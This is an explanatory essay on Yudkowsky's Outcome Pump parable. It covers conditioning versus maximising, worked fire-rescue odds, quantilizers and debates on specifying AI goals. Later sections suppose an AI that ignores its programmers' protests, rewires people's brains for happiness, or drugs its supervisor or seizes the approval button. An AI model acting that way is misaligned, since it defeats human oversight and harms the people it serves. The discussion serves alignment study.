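A limit on the device's size is an obvious condition to try. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that with enough entries, a program that stores the answers in a table is longer than one that computes them, even if the table is compressed as efficiently as possible. For a robot in a building with 1,000 squares of floor, a table of the best first step from every square to every other has about a million entries. If the building also has 20 doors that may be open or locked, the table needs about a trillion. A program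 that searches a map for the shortest route would handle all of these cases and fit on a page.

So a small device that copes with a trillion cases isn't using a lookup table, but it might not be planning either. A robot that keeps its right hand on the wall will get out of many buildings without a map. AlphaGo's network learned good moves from a huge number of games and doesn't look ahead. A trained network can be a compromise between search programs, which are short but can be slow, and lookup tables, which are fast but enormous.

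A broader version of the conjecture allows for this by requiring agent-like structure either in the device or in something in its history. Block's table fits this version because people wrote it. The broader version is more plausible, but we can infer less from it about the finished device, which may be unable to plan anything new.

*Behavior versus structure* explains that the difference matters because agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not carry over to others. A robot that follows walls and a robot that uses a map might both escape from ten buildings. In an eleventh, the wall might lead the first robot back to its starting point without passing the exit. It would then circle forever, while the second robot would find the way out.

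### The cost of blind trial and error

A device could avoid needing either a model or a table by trying things at random until something works. This quickly becomes hopeless. A 100-bit target is as improbable as a hundred fair coins all landing heads, so on average it takes 2^100 tries to hit. At a billion tries a second, the time needed is

2^100 ÷ 10^9 ≈ 1.27 × 10^21 seconds ≈ 40 trillion years

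That is nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

A model doesn't solve this problem by itself. A robot that could simulate a billion random plans a second would also need 40 trillion years. Simulation would let it discover that a floor is weak without falling through it, but to reduce the number of tries, the robot has to exploit some structure in the problem. Suppose the hundred coins are switches on a lock, and each one clicks when it is in the right position. Somebody could then open the lock with at most a hundred flips, without knowing anything about its mechanism.

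Natural selection gets much of its power in a similar way. A slightly better eye can persist and be improved later, so the improvements don't all have to appear at once. Natural selection has produced extraordinarily improbable results without a world model, so powerful results don't in general require prediction. But it needed a vast number of trials, and most of the candidates died.

Prediction is much harder to avoid for a device that has to succeed on its first attempt in a new situation. A rescue robot, for example, can't find a route through a burning building by repeated trial and error. Richens and colleagues similarly suggest that an animal has to do well without repeated attempts if failure could kill it, in which case their theorem implies that it must have learned a model.

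### What a time loop can compute

The Outcome Pump can repeat the fire as often as necessary, so it can rely on chance instead of planning and only has to detect success. For the user, a request with a 1 in 2^100 chance of success takes no longer than one with a 1 in 10 chance.

In 1991, the roboticist Hans Moravec described how a machine that could send signals into its own past might solve hard problems almost at once. For instance, a program for opening a lock with a hundred unmarked switches could receive a combination from its own future and try it. If the combination works, the program sends it back, and if not, it sends back the next one on the list. The combination it sends must be the same as the one it received, which is impossible if that combination was wrong. In the only consistent history, the program receives the right combination and has to check it only once.

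Scott Aaronson's 2005 work on postselection is closer to the Pump. Postselection is a form of conditioning that keeps only the runs of a computation in which a chosen event occurs. With postselection, an ordinary computer could solve any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. To fit a school's lessons into a timetable, for example, it would guess a timetable at random and keep only the runs in which the guess passed the check. Aaronson proved that a quantum computer with postselection could efficiently solve exactly the problems in a larger class called PP. A typical PP problem is deciding whether more than half of all possible switch settings would open a lock.

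In 2008 Aaronson and John Watrous showed that a different kind of time loop could do even more. In their model, which came from the physicist David Deutsch, whatever enters the loop must have the same probabilities when it comes out. A computer with such a loop could efficiently solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, which an ordinary computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an astronomical amount of time. These problems include finding the winner of games such as Hex on large boards. A quantum computer with such a loop could efficiently solve only the same problems.

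The Pump keeps or discards whole runs, so postselection describes it better than Deutsch's loops do. Most computer scientists expect postselection to be weaker, although nobody has proved it.

All of these results assume a machine that never breaks. A Pump whose failure rate limits it to about 30 bits would almost certainly break before it found the combination for the hundred switches. To have an even chance of finding it, the Pump would have to fail less than once in 10^30 runs. If a safe solution and a dangerous one both meet the request, the base distribution determines which is more likely to appear, because postselection doesn't favour the safe one.

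The Pump therefore proves that a device could, in principle, achieve a very improbable result without a model or a plan, but it gives us no reason to expect this from a robot that bears the consequences of every failed attempt.

### Whether a model and a search amount to agency

A car's route planner has a map, predicts how long each road will take, and compares many routes to whatever destination the driver enters. It has a model and a search, and the driver can give it a new destination in seconds, but hardly anyone would say that it intends to get there.

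The main views of agency disagree about this case. Someone taking the intentional stance can predict the planner's suggestions quite well by saying that it wants the quickest route. The planner also passes the causal test if it has live traffic reports, since it will recommend another road when the usual one becomes slow. Searle would reply that it only behaves as if it wanted something. Anyone who starts from outcomes will notice that the planner moves nothing until somebody drives the car.

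Intention probably requires more than a model and a search. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intending to do something is different from wanting to do it and believing that it is possible. Somebody who intends to catch the noon train stops asking herself whether to go, works out how to get to the station, and turns down a lunch that would make her late. A route planner that recalculates every few seconds has no such commitment to its route and switches as soon as another is a minute faster. A robot could come closer to having intentions by storing its plans, resisting changes to them and rejecting new tasks that conflict with them. The theorems about world models don't imply that a capable device must do this.

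Whether a device has a model and a search matters more for predicting its behaviour than whether it has intentions. If it has a model and a search, we should expect it to find routes that nobody showed it, including ways round obstacles we put there deliberately. We shouldn't expect this of a weather simulator, which has a detailed model but doesn't search for ways to change the weather. Competence at many long tasks is good evidence of a model. To find out whether a trained network also searches, researchers usually have to test it on unfamiliar problems or look inside it. Richens and colleagues cite studies suggesting that some networks have learned to plan without a built-in planner.

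## What a machine that resets time would actually do

In Yudkowsky's story, the user asks for the woman to be far from the building, and the gas main explodes. Whether a Pump would do this depends on probabilities that the story leaves out. But the reset rule is simple enough that we can assume some probabilities and work out the result.

### From resets to odds

The formula for the final odds comes from adding up the runs. Any one run ends in outcome x and escapes a reset with probability p(x) × (1 − r(x)), and S, the sum of this over all outcomes, is the chance that a run survives at all. The user might get x because the first run survives with x, or because the first run resets and the second survives with x, and so on:

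P(x) = p(x) × (1 − r(x)) × [1 + (1 − S) + (1 − S)² + …]

The series in brackets sums to 1/S, which gives the formula. This sum is also the average number of runs the Pump goes through, including the discarded ones.

In the simplest kind of request, the Pump resets every future that fails the request and no others. S is then the base probability that the request is met, and the Pump multiplies the probability of every acceptable outcome by 1/S. This is conditioning, which keeps only the cases that meet a requirement and leaves their relative odds unchanged. Maximising would instead mean choosing the highest-scoring outcome, however unlikely it was in the base distribution.

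### The fire in numbers

Suppose that, without a Pump, firefighters have a 2% chance of getting the woman out. She has a 0.5% chance of falling from a window, and there is a 0.001% chance that the gas main explodes and throws her clear. Otherwise she stays inside. (These figures are invented.)

If the user asks only for her to be outside, S is 0.02 + 0.005 + 0.00001 = 0.02501. Dividing each figure by S gives an 80% chance of a rescue, a 20% chance of a fall and a 0.04% chance of an explosion. A rescue is still 2,000 times as likely as an explosion, as it was before the user pressed Enter.

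But the user in the story makes the reset less likely the further she gets from the building. Suppose that a rescue or a fall leaves her 20 metres from its centre, that an explosion throws her 60 metres, and that the chance of escaping a reset grows tenfold with every 10 metres. The explosion is then 10,000 times as likely to escape as the other two. If staying inside always leads to a reset, the relative weights are

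- rescue: 0.02
- fall: 0.005
- explosion: 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.1

These add up to 0.125, so the explosion now has a probability of 80%.

The explosion can also be the machine's most likely result without any preference for distance. Suppose the user asks only for her to be outside, but the nearest fire engine is so far away that a rescue has a one in ten million chance, and bars on the windows make a fall impossible. The explosion's base probability is still only one in 100,000, but this is a hundred times the chance of a rescue.

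| Situation | Rescue | Fall | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Pump | 2% | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| Pump set to "outside" | 80% | 20% | 0.04% |
| Pump set to favour distance steeply | 16% | 4% | 80% |
| Pump set to "outside", with rescue almost impossible and no falls | 1% | 0% | 99% |

The result therefore depends on the base distribution, the steepness of the future function and the rarity of the request. If the chance of escaping a reset only doubled with every 10 metres, the explosion would be 16 times as likely to escape as a rescue, and its final probability would be 0.6%. The explosion and a rescue become equally likely outcomes when the factor for every 10 metres reaches about 6.7. As the function gets steeper, the Pump comes closer to maximising distance, and the base distribution matters less.

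The woman's fall is harder to explain than the explosion. In the story, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck after the user rules out explosions. With the invented figures, a rescue is still four times as likely as a fall. If firefighters carry her across the street while a fall leaves her beside the wall, favouring distance makes a rescue even more likely relative to a fall. The fall would be the more likely outcome only if the base distribution were different or the deadline were very early. Falling takes about a second and a rescue takes minutes, so a Pump that checked her position after five seconds would reset nearly every future in which firefighters were on their way.

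### The Regret Button

The Emergency Regret Button would help more than the story suggests. Suppose that after a fall or an explosion, the user manages to press the button 99% of the time, and is killed or knocked out first the other 1%. Pressing it always causes a reset, so the button divides the weight of both disasters by 100. With the Pump set to "outside", the chance of a rescue rises from 80% to 99.7%. With the steep setting, it rises from 16% to 95%. Even when a rescue starts with a chance of one in ten million, the button raises its final probability from 1% to 50%.

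The machine also puts the user in danger, because the only disasters it doesn't undo are those in which the user can't press the button. Under the steep setting, the user's chance of death or unconsciousness is 0.84% without the button (1% of the 84% chance of a disaster) and 5% with it. When rescue is almost impossible, the button raises this chance from 1% to 50%.

If the building explodes and time continues, something has almost certainly stopped the user from pressing the button, so the burning beam isn't a coincidence that Yudkowsky needed for the plot. The story is misleading only if readers conclude that the button is useless.

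### A limit on the harm

Conditioning can make a disaster more likely, but only up to a limit. Let c(x) be the harm that outcome x causes, where harm is never negative, and let p be the base probability of the request. Before conditioning, the expected harm is the sum of p(x) × c(x) over all outcomes. Conditioning removes the outcomes that fail the request and divides the probabilities of the rest by p. Removing terms can't increase the sum, so

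expected harm after conditioning ≤ (expected harm before) ÷ p

In the example, p is 0.02501, so an outcome can become at most about 40 times as likely. The explosion reaches this limit, rising in probability from 0.001% to 0.04%. Other harms can become less likely. If the woman would die if she stayed inside, fell or was caught in an explosion, the Pump reduces her chance of death from 98% to 20%.

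The same reasoning works for graded requests if we replace p with S, so the Pump can't multiply any expected harm by more than its average number of runs. Suppose the steep setting never resets an explosion and resets 99.99% of rescues and falls. S is then 0.0000125, so the Pump needs 80,000 runs on average and makes the explosion 80,000 times as likely, raising its chance from 0.001% to 80%.

This is also a reason to worry about patching a request. If a rescue has a 2% chance, ruling out explosions barely changes the limit, because nearly all the acceptable futures remain. But if a rescue has a one in ten million chance, explosions make up 99% of the acceptable futures, so ruling them out raises the limit from about 99,000 times to ten million times. If the user has overlooked some other disaster that meets the patched request, that disaster can become a hundred times as likely as under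 the original request.

### When the Pump breaks

Breakdowns limit both the harm a Pump can do and the requests it can fulfil. Suppose it breaks in one run in a thousand, regardless of what is happening at the fire. Then at least one run in a thousand avoids being reset, so the Pump can't make any outcome more than a thousand times as likely as it would be without the Pump.

This makes a fragile Pump safer than a reliable one. With the Pump set to "outside", breakdowns reduce the chance of a rescue only from 80% to 77%. With the steep setting, they reduce the chance of an explosion from 80% to 1%, though the user usually ends up with a broken Pump and the woman still inside. A designer could build in the breakdowns to make the Pump safer.

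Breakdowns are less reassuring if disasters can cause them. Suppose the user has ruled out explosions, but half of all explosions destroy the Pump before it can reset time. Those explosions will not be undone, whatever the user requested. They make up very few of the surviving futures when the chance of rescue is 2%, but about 98% when it is one in ten million, even if the Pump never breaks for any other reason.

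Faulty scanners cause a similar problem. If, in one run in 10,000, they wrongly report that she is outside, this adds less than half a percentage point of false successes to the ordinary request. But when only a rare explosion or a still rarer rescue could get her out, she is still inside and the scanners are wrong in about 91% of the surviving futures, because a false report is more likely than her getting out.

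### Quantilizers

The limit on harm is also the basis of a design for safer AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the quantilizer, which its researcher Jessica Taylor proposed that year as an alternative to maximising a score. Maximising can lead to solutions that do damage the score doesn't count. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top 10%, say, and picks one of these at random according to the base probabilities.

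Suppose a rescue robot's score is the woman's distance from the building, and one in 10,000 of the plans that people might choose involves explosives. If these plans score highest, a maximiser would always use explosives. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of plans would use them 1% of the time, and one that picks from the top 10% would use them 0.1% of the time.

Picking from the top 10% means conditioning on an event with a probability of 0.1. As MIRI reports, Taylor proved that the expected harm is then at most 10 times what it would be if we picked straight from the base distribution, and that no other strategy with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. To see why, suppose that all the harm comes from one action, but we don't know which. To keep the expected harm within 10 times the original, we can't make any action more than 10 times as likely. Within that limit, we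 get the highest expected score by making the top actions 10 times as likely and dropping the others, which is what the quantilizer does.

*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) describes this as a trade-off between the score and whatever the score leaves out. Keeping the top 100% means imitating the base distribution, which limits unscored harm but doesn't improve the score. Maximising gives the best score but no guarantee about unscored harm. Choosing a percentage between these extremes gives the best score available for a given guarantee.

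A Pump set to "outside" resembles a quantilizer in that both select from a base distribution. But a quantilizer's designer chooses how selective it is, whereas a Pump's user chooses the result, so the Pump's selectivity depends on how unlikely that result is. Somebody who samples from the top 1% of actions knows that any expected harm can grow at most a hundredfold, but the user outside the burning building doesn't know whether "outside" will take 40 runs or ten million. A quantilizer also has to estimate each action's score in advance, while the Pump lets events happen and checks the result.

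The guarantee has weaknesses, some of which also apply to the Pump. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when they make repeated decisions. Taylor's example is a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute, with both choices equally likely in the base distribution. Another computer records the choices as zeros and ones and eventually runs the record as code. If the trading program picks from the top half of its options each time, it can at most double the chance of each choice. But over 20 choices it can make a particular sequence about a million times as likely, and that sequence might be part of a dangerous program. Choosing all 20 at once from the top half of possible sequences would keep the factor at two, but the trading program would have to plan them together. Similarly, ten separate requests of a Pump, each with a limit of 40, could multiply the chance of a disaster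 that depends on all ten results by 40^10, or about 10^16.

The guarantee also offers little protection if ordinary behaviour already carries large risks. Suppose a typical action saves 100 lives on average but kills 99 people through side effects that nobody scored. In the worst case, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% would kill 990 people, and nothing ensures that the number it saves would rise as much.

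Choosing the base distribution is also difficult. One option is to train a program to predict what a person would do and use its predictions. A very accurate program might be nearly certain of one action, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A less accurate program would offer more options, but some would come from its mistakes rather than from anything the person might do. The reference entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

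A well-known objection to any system that aims for "good enough" is that it might build a maximiser to do the job. MIRI answers that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if handing over to a maximiser is very improbable under its base distribution. For example, if the distribution is based on what people would do, and one person in a million would hand over, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of actions will do so at most once in 10,000 decisions.

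### The dispute over what the Pump samples

Readers have used quantilizers to argue that the story is wrong. One objector pointed out that people get out of burning buildings alive much more often than explosions throw them out, so the Pump will usually produce a rescue unless the future function strongly favours explosions. Even a 99% chance of a reset wouldn't be enough. With the invented figures, if the Pump resets 99% of rescues and falls but no explosions, the probability of an explosion is only about 4%. The objector accepted that asking for the woman to be 100 metres away in five seconds might produce something strange, but thought that allowing 20 minutes would probably save her. On this view, a request is dangerous only if it was very unlikely to come true anyway.

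A defender of the story replied that Yudkowsky refers to a project for wording wishes so carefully that a hostile genie can't twist them. The defender also suggested that the Pump might favour outcomes in some other way, such as by minimising energy use. But Yudkowsky specifies that the Pump repeats events until it gets an acceptable outcome, so neither hostility nor saving energy affects the result. The defender conceded this and made the better objection that the Pump doesn't use the user's own estimate of the odds.

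That objection can change the result. The 2% chance of a rescue might mean that a crew is already outside and that small chance events in the next few minutes decide whether they reach her. Resetting gives those events another opportunity to turn out well. But it might instead mean that the user doesn't know where the crew is, and there is a 2% chance they are close enough to be sure of saving her. If they are across town when the user presses Enter, every run will start with them there, so resetting won't help.

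In the second case, the Pump can't raise the chance of a rescue above 2%. The other 98% of the time, only a fall or an explosion can get her outside, and a fall is 500 times as likely as an explosion. Overall, the probabilities are 2% for a rescue, about 97.8% for a fall and 0.2% for an explosion. The explosion has become about 200 times as likely, although the user would have calculated that it could become at most 40 times as likely. That limit is correct only for the chances that events actually have from one run to the next, not for the user's uncertainty about facts that are already settled.

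If physics is deterministic, the Pump can't work, because every run will be identical. The readers therefore looked for the necessary randomness in quantum mechanics, which gives only probabilities for many very small-scale events. One of them described a Pump without a time machine. It relies on the many-worlds interpretation, in which each possible result of a quantum event happens in its own branch of reality. A bomb destroys everything in any branch where the request fails, so survivors exist only in branches where it succeeds.

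It isn't clear which outcomes quantum chance would favour in a burning building. The defender guessed that a tiny amount of extra heat in the right place could start a chain reaction in the gas, whereas changing somebody's mind would require moving a lot of matter in the brain. The objector thought the opposite, since a neuron is very small compared with the hole in a pipe that would cause a serious leak. If so, chance might more easily make the woman jump, lead the firefighters to hurry or corrupt the scanners. Neither calculated the probabilities, and the defender admitted to not trusting any reasoning about events this unlikely.

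Yudkowsky's text doesn't fully fit the quantum reading. He suggests that a powerful enough Pump might cause aliens to turn up nearby at the right moment. As another reader pointed out, those aliens would have set out long before the user pressed Enter, and resetting a few minutes can't change that. This reader concluded that the Pump is magic, and that its base distribution is whatever the user ought to believe given what they have seen. If so, the original 2% is the right figure, and the objector's case is strong.

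Another participant argued that if the Pump samples from a bizarre distribution, the story no longer shows that something is wrong with the wish, only that somebody has built a machine that samples strangely. The defender more or less agreed, but replied that physics is a bizarre distribution by human standards, as are many others we might sample from.

The invented figures support the participant's point, because the same request for her to be "outside" leads to a rescue in one case and an explosion in another, and only the base distribution differs. However, the user can't replace the laws of physics or move the fire engine. They can only change the request, and they also need to know the distribution to tell whether the request is safe.

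The Pump still differs from a malicious genie, which would pick the cruellest outcome that fitted the words, however unlikely. The Pump doesn't favour cruelty, so if a request usually comes true harmlessly, it will usually do so with the Pump too. Yudkowsky's claim that no wish is safe is therefore too strong for the machine he describes, although it is a reasonable warning about very unlikely wishes. Unfortunately, a Pump would be most useful for those wishes. If something has an even chance of happening anyway, conditioning on it can at most double any expected harm, but it also only doubles the user's chance of getting it.

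## What stories about wish-granting machines can show

Norbert Wiener, who had helped to define purpose as feedback in 1943, compared powerful machines to wishes that go wrong before Yudkowsky did. He made the comparison in a 1960 article for *Science* and in his book *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964).

One of Wiener's examples is W. W. Jacobs's short story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902). A sergeant major returns from India with a dried paw that grants wishes, and a friend uses it to wish for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where the friend's son works brings news that the machinery has killed the son. The company accepts no responsibility but gives the family £200. The father then wishes his son back, and when something knocks at the door, he uses his last wish to send it away.

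Wiener argued that magic in such tales grants exactly what people ask for, even when they should have asked for something else, and he expected the same of automation. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before realising that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine programmed to win a war game would sacrifice its own side unless the definition of victory included survival. Speed makes this worse, because a fast machine may finish before people know enough to intervene.

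The old stories don't fit this point very well. Wiener also cites the *Arabian Nights* tale of a fisherman who opens a sealed jar and frees a genie who has vowed to kill his rescuer. That genie is hostile, rather than too literal in granting a request. In Jacobs's story, a holy man put the spell on the paw to teach people that interfering with fate is dangerous. Readers can therefore blame the genie or the holy man instead of the wish. The bottle factory is a better example because it has no villain.

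### A genie without a mind

The Outcome Pump can't be malicious either, and it can't misunderstand a request, because it doesn't interpret anything. If the result is terrible, the request must have allowed it. Yudkowsky argues in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that the user wanted the woman to go on living but asked for her to be further from the building.

A story about an impossible machine can legitimately serve as a counterexample to a general claim. One coherent counterexample, however far-fetched, is enough to refute the claim that a powerful machine can harm its user only through hostility or misunderstanding.

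The story also shows that a machine that does what I ask is guaranteed to give me what I want only if I want every outcome that satisfies the request. People usually leave this premise unstated, and they rarely have to think about it with human helpers. A neighbour asked to get somebody out of a fire wouldn't consider blowing up the house, so it doesn't occur to us to forbid it.

But a story can't show how often the premise fails, because its author decides what happens and readers expect wishes to go wrong. A family is far more likely to receive £200 from a repaid debt than as compensation for a son's death in a factory, so a Pump set to produce £200 would usually do so harmlessly. As with the explosion at the fire, the result depends on the base distribution as well as the wish, although the post discusses only the wish.

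### Three kinds of genie

Yudkowsky divides genies into three kinds. With the first, it is safe to say, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for." With the second, no wish is safe. The third kind isn't very powerful or intelligent. He says the Pump is the second kind. One reader complained that he asserts this classification and describes an example of one kind, but doesn't argue that the classification is right.

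Yudkowsky's argument that no wish is safe starts from how people think of patches. The user forbids an explosion after foreseeing that it would kill the woman. People work out from their values that they shouldn't blow up a burning building with their mother inside, rather than starting with a rule against it. A user who enters such rules one by one records conclusions but leaves out the values that produced them. Yudkowsky compares this to teaching a machine arithmetic by entering every sum, such as "fifteen plus fifteen equals thirty", as a separate fact. He also quotes version 1.1 of the Open-Source Wish Project's wish for immortality, which specifies a body that heals three standard deviations faster than average and no illness lasting more than ten days in a row or fifteen days in a year.

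He then asks what the user cares about besides distance. The woman should be alive, unhurt and preferably not traumatised, so a firefighter would be a better rescuer than a giant purple monster, though the monster would be better than the fire. Her life is worth more than the family dog's, but he also asks whether it is worth more than a murderer's, or than every surviving copy of a Bach fugue, and whether saving only her head counts as a rescue if a team is waiting outside to freeze it. Yudkowsky writes that all these judgements together have a finite Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that would produce them), but not necessarily a small one. He concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because nobody can foresee which judgements a particular future will require.

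The dilemmas show that ranking every possible future takes a great deal of information. But a wish only has to pick out a set of futures that are all acceptable. A user who can't decide whether saving the woman would justify a murderer's death can exclude every future in which anybody dies. The user could ask for a firefighter to bring her out of the front door within twenty minutes and for a paramedic to find her healthy. This request excludes both the explosion and the fall without requiring the user to decide how much a Bach fugue is worth. A later commenter similarly objected that Yudkowsky's solution, a genie with a complete set of human values, is more than we need to keep a machine within common-sense moral limits.

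Narrow requests, like patches, can make any outcome the user has overlooked more likely. They also can't exclude every bad outcome. The firefighter might bring her out safely while the fire spreads to a nursery next door.

Whether Yudkowsky is right depends on what "safe" means. He is roughly right if a wish is safe only when no bad future could satisfy it, because the user would have to anticipate every way a future can be bad. If a wish is safe when it will very probably turn out well, much shorter wishes can be safe, provided that ordinary events would often fulfil them. The story supports the stricter claim, but people who ask whether a machine is safe are usually asking how likely it is to cause harm.

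A wish can also refer to values without describing them, as when somebody asks a shopkeeper for "whatever my daughter usually buys" without saying what the daughter likes. Similarly, the Regret Button's rule, "reset if the user presses this", is very short but draws on everything the user cares about. The wish that Yudkowsky considers safe for the first kind of genie is a single sentence, and it is safe because the genie already shares the user's values. His conclusion is therefore best understood as a claim that the wish and the genie together must contain the information about human values, even if the wish alone does not.

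### Knowing what the user meant

In 2013 a commenter called Jiro objected that the Pump is a poor guide to intelligent machines because it doesn't understand anything. Jiro argued that a machine intelligent enough to plan a rescue would understand that "get my mother out" means getting her out alive.

The writer Rob Bensinger developed the standard reply that September, usually summed up as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". People who share Jiro's view assume that a superintelligent machine would grant a wish badly only if it were stupid, weak or malicious. Bensinger argued that it could also predict exactly what the user meant but not use that prediction to choose its actions. A route planner may contain the toll for every road in the country and still recommend the most expensive route, because its program minimises time.

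Bensinger argued that even if we give the machine the goal of doing what we mean, somebody has to write that goal in a form the machine can already carry out. He distinguished the seed, the program that people write, from the superintelligence it might turn itself into. The seed can't yet understand an instruction such as "be friendly", so its programmers have to give it some test of friendliness to aim for. If the test is slightly wrong, the machine will become extremely good at passing the wrong test. It may later discover what the programmers wanted, but this will only add a fact to its model of the world, and nothing in its program will make it change the test.

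Bensinger also suspected that meaning could be harder to program than values, because it might turn out to be thousands of separate problems. One reader replied that AI designers will have to solve those problems anyway, since nobody would call a machine superintelligent if it couldn't hold a conversation. This is a good answer to the concern about extra work, but it leaves open how to make the machine act on its understanding.

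The reply relies on David Hume's idea that beliefs can't move anybody to act without some desire. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends this to machines with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He allows for exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is a reason to reject the claim that understanding guarantees good behaviour. But it is about which minds are possible, so we can't use it to estimate how often the machines people actually build will have understanding without behaving well. Another reader pointed out that Bensinger's argument assumes a goal written by hand, which is not how developers make language models.

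### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, discusses a scenario in which a superintelligence with the goal of making people happy rewires their brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. He argues that such a machine would be incoherent, because we are supposed to believe both that it is too intelligent for anybody to stop and that it thinks benevolence could mean doing something to people violently against their will. He remarks that if a person proposed this plan, most of us would question their sanity.

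Loosemore's main argument is that the machine would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it sometimes has to cut its reasoning short. Suppose its programmers tell it that the plan is the result of such an error. The scenario works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. He calls the assumption behind this reply the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and thinks that no intelligent system could accept the doctrine while knowing how fallible it is.

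He blames the scenario on picturing AI as a machine that reasons with explicit statements and maximises a number. His alternative is a system of many small elements that adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. No single statement contains the goal, so a mistake in one place needn't ruin the result. He wrote in 2014 that no system of the first kind had reached human-level intelligence, and that people are systems of the second kind. The neural networks in today's language models are closer to his second kind, although developers still train them by improving a numerical score.

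According to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, Yudkowsky doesn't think the machine would be certain of its own conclusions. In his view, it would listen to the protests and correctly conclude that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, but it would carry on because nobody programmed it to want what they want. A defender of Loosemore's paper complained that this merely repeats the position the paper calls incoherent.

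Who is right depends on what the goal refers to. Suppose the goal is to do whatever the programmers meant by "happiness", and the machine has guessed that they meant high levels of dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. The protests are strong evidence that it guessed wrong, and Loosemore is right that ignoring them would be bad reasoning. But if the goal is simply a high dopamine level, the protests are no evidence that the plan will fail, so the machine can admit every weakness on Loosemore's list and continue without contradicting itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has since proposed building machines with the first sort of goal. These machines would start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's behaviour.

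Loosemore also predicts that a badly designed machine would notice the contradiction and modify itself to become safe. In the forum version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the machine becomes only "probably" safer. The dopamine machine has no such contradiction, so it has no reason to modify itself. His seven billion examples don't all support him either. An accountant may understand perfectly what legislators intended a tax law to do and still help a client get round it.

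Loosemore is more convincing about code that checks a plan with the programmers. Yudkowsky thinks such code is a good idea, but he warns that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult the programmers before acting would rewire them without asking first. The danger comes from telling the machine to maximise their approval, and code that makes their permission a condition of every action rules out the rewiring.

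### The dispute over language models

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made human values look much easier to specify than MIRI had suggested. A model such as GPT-4 could give sensible judgements about whether an outcome was good, and its developers could run it as often as they liked. They therefore seemed to have a workable specification, which earlier writers had expected to be very hard to produce. Barnett did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand people.

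Other readers did make that claim, and Yudkowsky rejected it in a note of May 2024. He writes that the central example isn't about an AI, and that he would have used one if he had been describing something AIs couldn't do. The point matters to AI because it concerns how much information has to go into a superintelligence's goals, however well it can already predict human judgements.

Barnett replied in the comments that he was criticising the parable's role in a larger argument, not the parable itself, and that parables are rarely wrong in a strict sense. In that argument, the parable illustrates how hard it is to specify a goal that separates every good outcome from every bad one. Researchers later called this problem outer alignment, and used inner alignment for the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the specified goal. Barnett argued that if a program can already judge outcomes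 well, designers only have to get an AI to care about that program's output, rather than about something as complicated as human values.

Yudkowsky answered that even a perfect judge wouldn't reduce the complexity of what has to go into the AI, and that nobody knows how to make an AI aim at anything in particular. The judge also has to be a physical object. If it is a person pressing a button, an AI that experiments could find that drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button also works. He objected to the terms "outer" and "inner" alignment because other people had invented them years after the post and they didn't match his view. Barnett was more optimistic that human supervisors could stay in control, partly because evaluating something tends to be easier than producing it.

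Another participant distinguished two arguments from complexity. The first is that complex values are hard to specify. The second is that designers don't know how to control an AI's values, so the values it ends up with resemble a random draw that favours simple ones, and human values aren't simple. Language models weaken only the argument about specification.

But another participant pointed out that the argument about random draws barely depends on the values being complex. If it takes N bits to write down some values, and a coin toss decides each bit, the chance of getting them all right is 1 in 2^N. Even values that took only 100 bits would come up about once in 10^30 draws. Designers who can't control an AI's values would therefore almost certainly miss simple values too. Complexity does matter if they can control some of the bits and have to leave the rest to chance.

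The necessary length of a description also depends on what the machine already contains. To make a Pump that has only scanners and a photograph select for "alive and well", the user would have to define life and health in terms of shapes and positions. A machine with a good model of human judgement needs only enough extra information to identify that model and use it, so the user doesn't have to write down all of human values, even though they are no less complex.

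In January 2025 somebody posted the question "Is 'hidden complexity of wishes problem' solved?" Suppose we give the Pump a language model that watches through the scanners and causes a reset unless it judges that the user would be happy with the outcome. It would recognise the explosion and the fall as disasters, so the user wouldn't have to think of them in advance. This would solve much of the problem the story illustrates.

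However, the Pump would also keep any bad future that the model approved by mistake, just as it keeps those that faulty scanners misreport. Suppose a rescue has a 2% chance and every other future is bad. To keep the chance of a disaster below 1%, the model must wrongly approve no more than about one bad future in 5,000. If the rescue has a one in ten million chance, the limit falls to one in a billion. A developer could test whether a model meets the first limit fairly easily, but would need billions of varied test cases for the second. The problem is therefore much closer to solved for modest wishes than for very unlikely ones.

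### Refining a machine through use

When the story appeared in 2007, a reader objected that people don't acquire technology this way. Engineers design a device with some effect in mind and improve it until users can reliably produce that effect. The Pump in the story has no such history, but one developed this way would presumably have a well-tested setting for getting people out of fires by the time anybody could buy it.

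Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough Pump could bring about a more powerful Pump, which could bring about another. Beyond some threshold, this growth would be too fast for trial and error to control. The genie would become stronger than its users, and methods that worked while it was weaker might then fail. He compared this to what happened to natural selection when it produced human beings.

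This reply assumes that each Pump makes the next one likely enough to reach, but the story doesn't include that premise. Runaway growth depends on it because a Pump usually breaks before it can fulfil a very unlikely request.

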